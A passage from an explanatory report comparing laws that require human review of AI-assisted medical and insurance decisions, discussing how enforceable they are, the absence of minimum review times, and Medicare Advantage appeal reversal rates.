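| French bioethics law | No, if patients know about the AI and its result | Nobody |
| Cicero's model law | Probably not, since a supervisor only has to be able to intervene | Nobody, unless care falls below the required standard |

The insurance rules are the easiest to enforce because they specify what the reviewer must consider before refusing care. If the law requires a doctor to consider a patient's history, a computer log showing that the doctor never opened it is strong evidence of a breach. An investigator has much less to check when a rule relies on terms such as "oversight", "supervision" and "ability to intervene".

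None of the rules in the table sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of cases. One reason is that a doctor may need only a few seconds to confirm a simple approval but half an hour for a complicated refusal. Another is that an insurer could meet a five-minute minimum by leaving files open on a screen. But without any limit, regulators have to argue about each case after the harm has happened.

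There is little evidence that anyone enforces these rules against hurried review. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act do not apply yet, so nobody can have broken them. Neither California nor Illinois appears to have published a penalty against an insurer or therapist for letting AI decide. This could mean that insurers and therapists comply, or that regulators haven't looked.

Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have been required to base decisions on the individual patient. In June that year, the insurers that the health department's inspector general examined still reversed 95% of the refusals of nursing-facility admission that patients or their providers appealed. New information may explain some of the reversals, and the figures don't show whether AI played any part. But they suggest that many refusals did not hold up on appeal, even though the rules required a qualified professional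 to review them.
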